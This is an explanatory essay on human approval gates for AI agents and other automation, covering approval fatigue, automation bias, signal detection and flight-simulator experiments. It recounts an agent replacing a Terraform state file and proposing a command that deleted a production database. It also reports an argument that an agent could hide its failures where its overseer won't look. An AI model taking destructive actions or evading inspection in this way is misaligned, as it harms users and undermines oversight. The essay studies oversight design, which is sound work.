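# Human approval as a control in automated operations: why it fails and how it can be designed

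## What an approval gate is and how to tell whether it works

Many automated systems wait for a person's approval before taking a step that would be hard to undo. An AI agent (a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software) shows its user a command and waits for a click. A deployment tool holds back a new version of a website until an engineer approves it. A hospital's prescribing software blocks an order that clashes with a patient's allergy until a doctor overrides the warning. Regulators and companies treat the person who approves the step as a safeguard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable, and that few people who build AI agents ask whether it is.

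An approval gate is a point at which an automated process stops until a person allows or refuses its next action. This person is the approver. The owner is the named person or role accountable for the consequences of the action, whether or not they approved it. The approver and the owner are the same in a one-person project, but in a company they are often different people, and sometimes nobody has decided who the owner is.

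### One request, from command to click

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its prompts in detail. Suppose the agent is tidying a project and decides to delete a folder of old build files. It writes the command `rm -rf build`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The software that runs the agent checks the command against the user's rules, finds none that allows or forbids it, and stops. A box then shows a short description of the command's purpose, its text, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes or no, and many prompts also offer a yes that covers similar commands in future. If the user picks yes, the folder is gone within a second or so. If the user picks no and types a reason, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach.

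The approver reads a command but has to judge its effect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests checking what exact files, account or host the command touches, whether it relies on a broad wildcard, whether anyone can reverse it, whether it could expose a credential, and whether a read-only command would do first. An approver can see that `rm -rf build` contains no wildcard, but can't tell from the text whether the folder holds the only copy of something. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, attributes 31 of them to prompts that display a command without its effect on the files. One of its examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

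An approver can read a command and still not know what it will do, as a deletion in February 2026 shows. Alexey Grigorev describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was removing duplicate cloud resources with Claude Code when the agent proposed `terraform destroy`. Terraform creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and this command removes everything listed in the current state file, Terraform's record of what exists. The agent's reason was that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found that logical. He had not noticed that the agent had unpacked an archive from his old computer, replacing the state file with one that listed his live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff took about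 a day to restore the data. Reading the command more carefully would not have prevented the loss, because Grigorev needed a list of what it would delete.

### Approving an action and watching it happen

Strictly speaking, Grigorev's case did not involve an approval gate, because the agent did not have to wait for him. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with him, he explains that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts. He saw the command and let it run. Rootly's summary describes this as approving the command, which is fair enough in ordinary speech.

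Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate from a switch by asking what the process would do without the person. The person is a gate if the process can produce no result without them, and a switch if it runs by default and they can only prevent or change the result. Baum and Laux place the break between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the human is absent, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system acts once the veto window closes. A gate therefore protects against an absent approver, but much less against one who is present and approves without reading.

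*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels "in the loop" for approving each decision and "on the loop" for monitoring with the power to intervene. It rates approval as the strongest control but also the slowest, and prone to rubber-stamping when volume rises. Monitoring, it says, keeps the work moving but depends on vigilance, which declines over time. It also claims that approving each action of an agent on a long task is "impossible by construction". That is too strong for current products, since *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at 15 systems and found that most of them do ask for approval of single commands or calls. It is fair to doubt that people can give so many prompts any thought, but that is a separate question from whether a system can ask for approval of each action.

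A single session usually mixes the two positions. Claude Code runs many read-only commands without asking, so the user only watches those, but it waits for approval before running others. Even the mode that skips prompts still prompts for dangerous `rm` commands unless the user turns that off too. So describing any system as having "a human in the loop" is incomplete unless the description specifies which actions had to wait for approval.

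Baum and Laux take the distinction further than most writers and hold that only the switch is oversight proper. An overseer stands outside the process and can correct it, whereas a person who must click "approve" for the process to run is part of it. In their view, someone who clicks without judgment is therefore in the loop but oversees nothing. They allow that one person can hold both roles, with some risk of conflict between them. The word "oversight" may not need so strict a definition, but the practical point holds either way. Installing a gate guarantees only that someone must click for the process to run, so any other benefit needs separate evidence.

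### What a gate is for

That evidence depends on the human's role. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who require a human in an automated decision rarely say what the human is there to do, which makes it impossible to assess whether adding one achieved anything. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons to the people affected, bearing liability, slowing the process and preserving a job. For approval gates in automated operations, the main roles are catching errors, authorising an act, assigning responsibility and slowing the process.

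Most people think of an approval gate as a way to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a reliable measure of what review achieves, but the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

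Authorising an act is a different job from preventing harm. Mitchell and colleagues trace the prevention of harm to aviation and the authorisation of consequential acts to the debate on autonomous weapons. Authorisation succeeds when the person entitled to decide approves an action and that same action then takes place. A finance director can therefore authorise a stack of payments by signing them without reading any.

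A gate can also assign responsibility by recording who approved a decision. It may do this even when it fails to catch the error, as happened with Grigorev, who blames himself and not the agent. It may also put the blame on someone who had no real power to change the outcome. Crootof and colleagues call such a person a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from Elish and Hwang.

Finally, a gate slows a process, and sometimes that is its whole purpose. A ten-minute delay between a request and its execution gives a colleague time to notice a mistake, even if the approver never reads the request. An approver who answers every request within a second removes most of this benefit, along with the gate's other benefits.

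### How gates fail

Approval fatigue is the fall in scrutiny as requests pile up, whatever its cause. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to what they are approving after clicking "approve" many times. Some give up on the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 reports to automatic approval. Users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

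Even a fresh approver facing a single prompt may trust a system too much, following its recommendation or taking its silence as a sign that all is well instead of checking for themselves. This is usually called automation bias. Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Grigorev accepted a plausible reason from an agent that had been useful to him all evening.

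Responsibility is unclear when several people could have stopped an action and each had reason to think the decision was someone else's. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a reported rule at Amazon that more senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If such a change takes down a service, the blame could fall on the junior engineer who submitted it, the senior engineer who approved it or the head of the team that runs the service. According to the column, it will probably fall on the person who made the final decision, fairly or not.

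### Four rates and a thousand requests

Four numbers describe how well a gate catches errors. The base rate is the share of requests that are harmful. The approval rate is the share of requests that the approver allows. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the approver refuses. False refusals are the harmless requests that the approver refuses, given as a count or as a share of all harmless requests.

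Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful (a base rate of 1%), and refuses 30. The approval rate is 97%, the same rate that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports for permission prompts in the company's own product. Whether the gate worked depends on how many of the 10 harmful requests were among the 30 refused.

| The 30 refused requests | Harmful requests refused | False refusals | Approval rate | Catch rate |
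|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 harmful ones and 20 harmless ones | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| 30 picked at random (average result) | 0.3 | 29.7 | 97% | 3% |
| 30 harmless ones | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

An approver who refuses at random, say by closing every thirty-third box out of irritation, catches 0.3 harmful requests on average and catches none about three times in four. The approval rate is the same in every row. A high approval rate alone therefore does not show whether the gate works, because a careful approver would produce one when harm is rare, and so would an approver who has stopped reading.

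Counting correct answers doesn't help either. The person in the top row catches every harmful request but wrongly refuses 20 harmless ones, so 98% of their answers are correct. Someone who approves all 1,000 requests is wrong only about the 10 harmful ones and scores 99%. When harmful requests are rare, a person who never refuses can score higher than one who catches every harmful request, because both kinds of mistake count equally.

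The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, since anyone can reach 100% by refusing everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models acted as the overseers, therefore reports both missed faults and wrongful rejections. It gives the example of a reviewer that rejects 99% of faulty recommendations and 58% of sound ones. Applied to the thousand requests above, those rates would stop nearly all of the 10 harmful ones and about 574 of the 990 harmless ones, which few users would tolerate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend judging overseers with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures how well a person distinguishes bad cases from good ones separately from how ready the person is to say no. *Beyond Accuracy* also checks whether a reviewer that rejected a faulty item named the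 actual fault, because a generally suspicious reviewer will reject some faulty items by luck.

The base rate matters because it moves the approval rate while the approver's behaviour stays the same. In a trial that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and 91.7% of 120 legitimate ones. That is a catch rate of 45%, with false refusals at about 8% of the harmless requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the overall approval rate came to 73%. Had only one request in a hundred been unsafe, and had people answered each kind exactly as they did, the approval rate would have been 91%. Nobody would have become any less careful. (Whether people do stay as alert when harm is that rare is another matter, and a trial with half its requests unsafe cannot settle it.)

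The approval rate also doesn't show why people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from growing trust in the agent. A vendor that takes a long run of approvals as a sign that users want fewer prompts may be misreading fatigue.

A gate's log is enough to calculate the approval rate but not the catch rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and a log of clicks covers only the last two. The log also does not label requests as harmful or harmless. People discover that an approved request was harmful only if someone notices the damage, and a refused request never runs, so nobody learns for certain what it would have done.

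Someone therefore has to determine which requests were harmful without relying on the approver's answers. One way is to have experts re-examine a sample of past requests, both allowed and refused. Another is to plant requests known to be harmful, as Anthropic did when it swapped a single dangerous command into each tester's session. Both methods need a large sample. An approver who catches one harmful request in four would still miss ten out of ten about 6% of the time, so a test with ten planted requests can barely distinguish a weak gate from a useless one. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, weigh the resources such testing requires against the ease of a checklist, which may be ineffective. A checklist can confirm that a prompt exists and that someone has the authority to answer it, but the European Union's data protection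 supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective only when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For a gate meant to catch errors, showing that impact requires measuring the catch rate and reporting false refusals alongside it.

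## Theories of why people supervise automation badly

People supervised automatic machinery long before they were asked to approve AI agents' commands, and psychologists have several explanations for why they often do it badly. Some attribute it to the work that automation leaves for people, and others to the supervisor's trust or attention. Another explanation is that much of what looks like carelessness is a sensible response to harm being rare. Which explanation applies matters when designing an approval gate, because a remedy that works under one can be useless under another.

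### What automation leaves for the operator

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator steps in when something goes wrong. Designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

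Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas beginners overshoot and make the output swing around the target. After a long time only watching, experienced operators may control the plant like beginners. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet operators usually take over because something is already wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

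Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Similarly, a senior engineer who reviews an agent's database commands learned what such commands do by writing them, but a newcomer may only ever have approved them.

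The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over quickly can't do this and has to decide with very little information. Of Bainbridge's arguments, this one applies best to approval gates. An agent may work alone for twenty minutes before it asks for approval, and its command may make sense only to someone who followed that work. Grigorev, who lost his course platform's database, did not know that his agent had replaced the state file.

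Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants traditionally made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an approver can click "yes" without noticing what they are approving. The half-hour limit matters less at an approval gate, where the process stops and alerts the approver, than when someone is monitoring commands an agent runs without asking.

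Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The computer makes decisions too fast for the operator to check each one, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear on what grounds he should reject one. Bainbridge calls this task impossible, which is too strong for many approval gates. It is often easier to judge whether a deletion is wanted than to write the script that performs it, and the approver may have information the agent lacks, such as which server the customers use.

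*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper of arguments and examples, and Bainbridge offers its remedies as suggestions for discussion. It has nevertheless remained influential. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to find where the ironies persist.

### Trust that does not fit the machine

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. Use means switching automation on or off by choice. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so an operator's bad habits may start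 with a designer's or manager's decision.

Parasuraman and Riley find that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the alarm ignored the base rate. Suppose an alarm sounds for 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Over 10,000 requests, it will sound about 10 times for harmful requests and about 500 times for harmless ones. Anyone who ignores it will be right about 98% of the times it sounds. A permission prompt that appears before every command is an even cruder alarm, because it doesn't distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones.

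Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain misuse and disuse largely through trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An agent here is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf. They distinguish trust from the act of relying on the machine. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only if time and workload allow. An approver with forty prompts waiting may therefore approve an action despite distrusting the agent.

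Whether trust is appropriate depends on calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a user trusts two agents almost equally even though one is far more reliable. Specificity is how much trust attaches to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability (temporal specificity).

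A user's trust in an agent can match its average reliability and still be too high for some tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99% of file edits right but only 80% of changes to cloud services, and four in five of its tasks are file edits. Its overall success rate is about 95%. A user who expects it to be right 95% of the time on every task is well calibrated overall, but trusts it far too much with cloud services. In Grigorev's case, the amount of trust that was warranted also changed over time. Running `terraform destroy` would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates until the agent replaced the state file, but his trust stayed the same after the replacement.

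Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can be based on. Performance is what the automation does and has done, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A long run of good results is evidence about performance, mostly on the kinds of task the user has seen. An explanation from the agent is evidence about process, but only if the user can check it. Grigorev had good results and an explanation, but he had not checked the explanation.

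### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and proposes that attention underlies both. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone writing a report while an agent works in another window will look at the report, because it progresses only when they work on it. With automation bias, the person attends to the machine's recommendation but looks less hard for evidence against it.

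Automation bias and complacency still differ in the kind of machine error that reveals them. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. An agent that describes a destructive command as routine cleanup gives wrong advice, while a safety filter that passes the same command without a warning gives none. An approver who guards against one kind of error might still miss the other.

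Young and Stanton propose another attentional explanation in *Attention and automation*, which is that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when they have too little to do. They would expect an approver with no other work to check less well than a moderately busy one, whereas that approver should check well if the problem is competition between tasks.

Simple learning may explain some of the same findings. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a connectionist computer model (one built from simple linked units) that reproduces the basic complacency effect and accounts for the effect of handing control back to the operator at intervals. This makes learning a plausible cause, though other causes could also fit these results.

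### When leniency is rational

Signal detection theory starts from what an ideal approver would do, whereas the explanations so far treat a missed harm as a sign that something has gone wrong with the approver or the job. An ideal approver who sees a wildcard in a delete command, for example, asks how much more often wildcards appear in harmful requests than in harmless ones. If they appear in 30% of harmful deletions and 6% of harmless ones, the evidence ratio is 5.

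Let p be the base rate. Before the approver reads anything, the odds that a request is harmful are p/(1 − p). After reading, the odds are that figure multiplied by the evidence ratio. Refusing is the better choice when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a missed harm, exceed the cost of a false refusal. So the ideal approver refuses when

evidence ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a missed harm)

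If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold at a base rate of 1% is 99 × 1/100, or about 1, so the approver should refuse the wildcard deletion. At a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 999 × 1/100, or about 10, and the approver should allow the same command.

The effect on the catch rate can be large. Suppose harmful and harmless requests vary in how suspicious they look, each following a bell curve of the same width, and the average harmful request is two standard deviations above the average harmless one. An ideal approver would then perform as follows.

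| Base rate | Evidence ratio needed to refuse | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 44% | 1.6% |

The catch rate falls by almost half, although the approver reads as carefully as before and is just as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The rarity of harmful requests is enough to make leniency rational, so a low catch rate alone does not show fatigue or misplaced trust.

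This defence holds only if the approver knows the base rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who has answered 500 has a 61% chance of having seen no harmful ones. That person can't tell whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, yet the two rates call for very different thresholds. Approvers who have never seen harm may become far more lenient than the real risk warrants, and each safe approval will seem to justify their leniency.

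### What reading is worth, and to whom

The formula tells an approver what to do with evidence, but gathering evidence takes time. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and careful reading catches 80% of the harmful ones. If a harmful request causes a loss of 10,000 dollars, reading one request prevents an average loss of 1/1,000 × 0.8 × 10,000, or 8 dollars. If the loss is 500 dollars, reading is worth 40 cents. For an approver whose time costs a dollar a minute, a request of the first kind justifies up to eight minutes of reading and one of the second kind 24 seconds. (This ignores the cost of false refusals and assumes that a refusal prevents the whole loss.)

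These calculations apply to a freelancer whose agent works on her own files, because she both spends the time and bears the loss. In a company, the approver spends the time, but the loss falls on the service's owner or its customers. An approver who expects to bear a twentieth of a 10,000-dollar loss gains 40 cents from reading the request, the same as if she bore all of a 500-dollar loss. Her manager sees her approve dangerous requests in two seconds, but for her, spending more than 24 seconds on one would be a waste of time.

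The same split changes her threshold for refusing. If a missed harm costs her only a twentieth of what it costs the company, but she bears all the delays and arguments caused by a false refusal, her cost ratio is 1/5, compared with the company's 1/100. At a base rate of 1%, she will refuse only when the evidence ratio exceeds about 20, while the company would want her to refuse above about 1. Training her to read commands will not close the gap between these thresholds.

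### Whether unread approval is complacent

To call an operator complacent, researchers need a benchmark for how much checking is optimal, and Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were making the charge without one. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they add that the label blames the operator for missing a signal when poor system design may be at fault.

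The objection is strong, because an operator with ten instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a fault appears, even if he divides his attention perfectly. At an approval gate, the value of reading a request gives a rough benchmark for complacency. Suppose a proper one-minute review costs a dollar. If each harmful request would cost 500 dollars, a review is worth only 40 cents, so someone who approves every request unread is not complacent. If each would cost 10,000 dollars, the same behaviour is complacent by the company's standard, though perhaps not by the approver's own.

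*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives a more formal benchmark for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the strategy with the lowest penalty. In earlier experimental data, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty than the optimum, so a formal test can sometimes support the charge of complacency. But the model's optimal strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. At an approval gate, a lower base rate of problems makes reading requests less valuable, so a benchmark from one task can't simply be applied to another.

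Gemma Innes-Jones would replace the label with two questions: whether the person perceived the risk, and whether they were willing to accept it. Aerossurance discusses her 2012 conference paper. In a near miss on a British railway in 2015, track workers had walked back along the line once with trains running and come to no harm, so they did it again after lunch. One safe walk had made them too confident, as 500 safe requests can make an approver. Someone who misjudges a risk needs better information, while someone who knowingly accepts a risk to others needs different incentives.

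### Whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add the stronger claim that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and the plans and outputs arrive faster than anyone can review them. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Each shortcut removes a chance to practise looking for evidence or considering alternatives. People need that practice to maintain their judgement, and beginners may never develop theirs.

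They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired approver may accept a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if nobody intends it, and these are even easier to approve without thinking. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect might also confine its failures to those parts of its work.

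The paper argues a position and does not measure the loop. Some of its evidence comes from activities quite unlike approving commands, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those findings don't show that an approver's catch rate falls. The loss of practice is better supported, because Bainbridge had already described it in plants where nobody used a language model.

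One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and will pass as people learn how far to trust agents, just as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine's user judges a document, whereas an agent's user must authorise a step in a plan already under way, which is harder. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. The second reply is weaker because they give no measure of how fast approvers adapt.

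Better tools are necessary, but tools and explanations alone will not solve the problem. Explanations can be wrong, users rarely study them closely, and they can increase misplaced trust. No interface will cure exhaustion after a long session or ensure that the approver is competent. Still, some tools require less effort from the approver than others. Grigorev had no list of deletions, which would have taken him very little effort to check.

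Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now, and that nobody has demonstrated the advances in alignment that some people expect to make it unnecessary. Training agents on human preferences won't produce those advances either if the ratings come from the same worn-down overseers, unless someone checks their approvals against an independent measure.

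### Where the remedies conflict

If approvers fail because they have lost skill, they need practice. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or train on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. Regular practice is hardest to justify where the automation works best, but Bainbridge observes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely step in. If approvers also fail because they have lost context, the system has to work in a way and at a pace that a person can follow, even when a faster method exists.

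The right remedy for inattention depends on which theory is correct. If other tasks draw approvers' attention away, an organisation should give them fewer other tasks. If attentional capacity shrinks when work is light, it should not leave approvers with nothing else to do, and perhaps should also avoid gates that need approval only twice a week.

Incentives also create a conflict. The value-of-reading calculations suggest that the person who spends time reading should also bear some of the loss. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an overseer who does not benefit when the output goes through. This removes a motive to approve bad requests, but the approver may then refuse too much because the delay falls on somebody else.

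The theories differ most on planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose them to detect failing attention. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they will then stop trusting the system. Signal detection theory also gives a reason for caution. Adding nine planted requests to every thousand raises the base rate from 0.1% to about 1%. If missing a planted request is as bad for the approver as missing a real one, the ideal threshold drops from about 10 to about 1. In the example above, the catch rate for real harm rises from 44% to 84%, but false refusals rise from about 16 to about 160 per thousand. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, the extra refusals do more than three times as much harm as the extra catches prevent. Planting errors to make people stricter therefore helps only if they were too lenient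 given how much each kind of mistake actually harms the owner.

An organisation can narrow down the cause before it picks a remedy. Suppose an approver used to catch 84% of harmful requests and now catches 44%. If the share of harmless requests refused has also fallen, from 16% to 1.6%, the approver can still tell the two kinds apart as well as before but has become more lenient, so the organisation can look for the cause in the base rate of harmful requests and the approver's incentives. If that share is still 16%, the approver has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and rest, practice or a clearer prompt is more likely to help.

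## Experiments on trust in automated advice

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested these theories in much the same way. They give someone a machine that is usually right, make it fail a few times, and count how often the person notices. The failure may be a missing warning or a wrong instruction. Most of the early experiments simulated flight, and NASA and the US Navy paid for several of them.

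### A light that stays green

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the instruments for faults. The system caught a constant share of faults for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the faults it missed.

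*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 adult participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, of which the better system caught 14 and the worse one 9. When the system caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer repaired it within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on while a pointer drifted away from the centre of its dial, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. After 40 minutes, participants whose system varied in reliability were catching over 80% of the missed faults, while those whose system never varied were still catching few. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but still caught fewer faults than the first.

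When a system's reliability stayed constant, how reliable it was made no detectable difference to how closely people watched it. People whose system missed seven faults every ten minutes watched it no more closely than people whose system missed two. With so few participants, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but signal detection theory would predict a large one, because frequent failures are a good reason to check. The researchers' explanation is that people form a view of the machine early and that steady experience gives them no reason to revise it.

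The researchers had also told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Some of the neglect may therefore have come from following instructions, but that can't explain the gap between the groups, because everyone heard the same instructions.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the faults the system missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This supports the view that people become complacent because other tasks compete for their attention. At least for sessions this short, it counts against Young and Stanton's worry that people with too little to do lose the capacity to pay attention.

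### An engine fire that was not there

Professional pilots also trust automation too much. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known failure, in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire warning on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots still shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

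The pilots themselves rejected the argument that even weak evidence might justify the shutdown. That argument relies on a missed fire being the greater danger, since it may destroy the aircraft, whereas an airliner can normally keep flying with one engine off. But looking at the other indicators would have taken the pilots only a few seconds.

The trial had no group flying without the automated display, so it can't show how much the automation contributed. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that made such a comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

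When Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues asked pilots how they had reached their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An approver who let a destructive command through might likewise sincerely describe a check that never took place. Interviews after an incident are therefore weak evidence of what an approver looked at.

### Missing prompts and wrong prompts

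Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a proper comparison in 1999, with students instead of pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that prompted them to press the right button. Of 100 events, the aid prompted correctly for 88, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong prompt for six. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

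| Events | Average number correct with the aid | Average number correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt from the aid | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 (no wrong prompt to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists call it an omission error when people miss something because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from it. Students with the aid made omission errors on 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students who had never had an aid missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, each contradicted by the gauges or map on the same screen. Students followed 65% of these prompts, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

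Students with the aid still scored five points higher than students without it, averaging 88.7. But a student who followed every prompt without checking the gauges would have scored 88. On average, the students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures and made errors on five of the 88 events it had handled correctly. Their checking therefore added less than one correct answer in a hundred. A manager who compared only the totals would see the five-point gain and might conclude that the human oversight was working.

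These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it too much, which fits Lee and See's point that trust and reliance are separate. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong prompts did obey fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), but that may only mean that students who checked the gauges discovered how often it was wrong.

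### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A machine can automate more or less of a job. It may only highlight readings, or it may diagnose the problem, recommend a response, or carry the response out. The "lumberjack effect" is the claim that performance improves with each step while the machine works and falls further when it fails, as a taller tree does. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend this claim, which comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

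The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated and then correlated that ranking with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across 16 experiments, routine performance rose with automation, with an average correlation of 0.51. Nine experiments also measured performance when the machine broke down and people had to do its task by hand. The average correlation in those was −0.34, with a decline in five of the nine. The harm looked far worse, with a correlation of −0.90, where the more automated system chose an action and the less automated one only analysed information, but that figure seems to come from only two experiments. The method also accounted for whether each difference was statistically significant, but not for its size.

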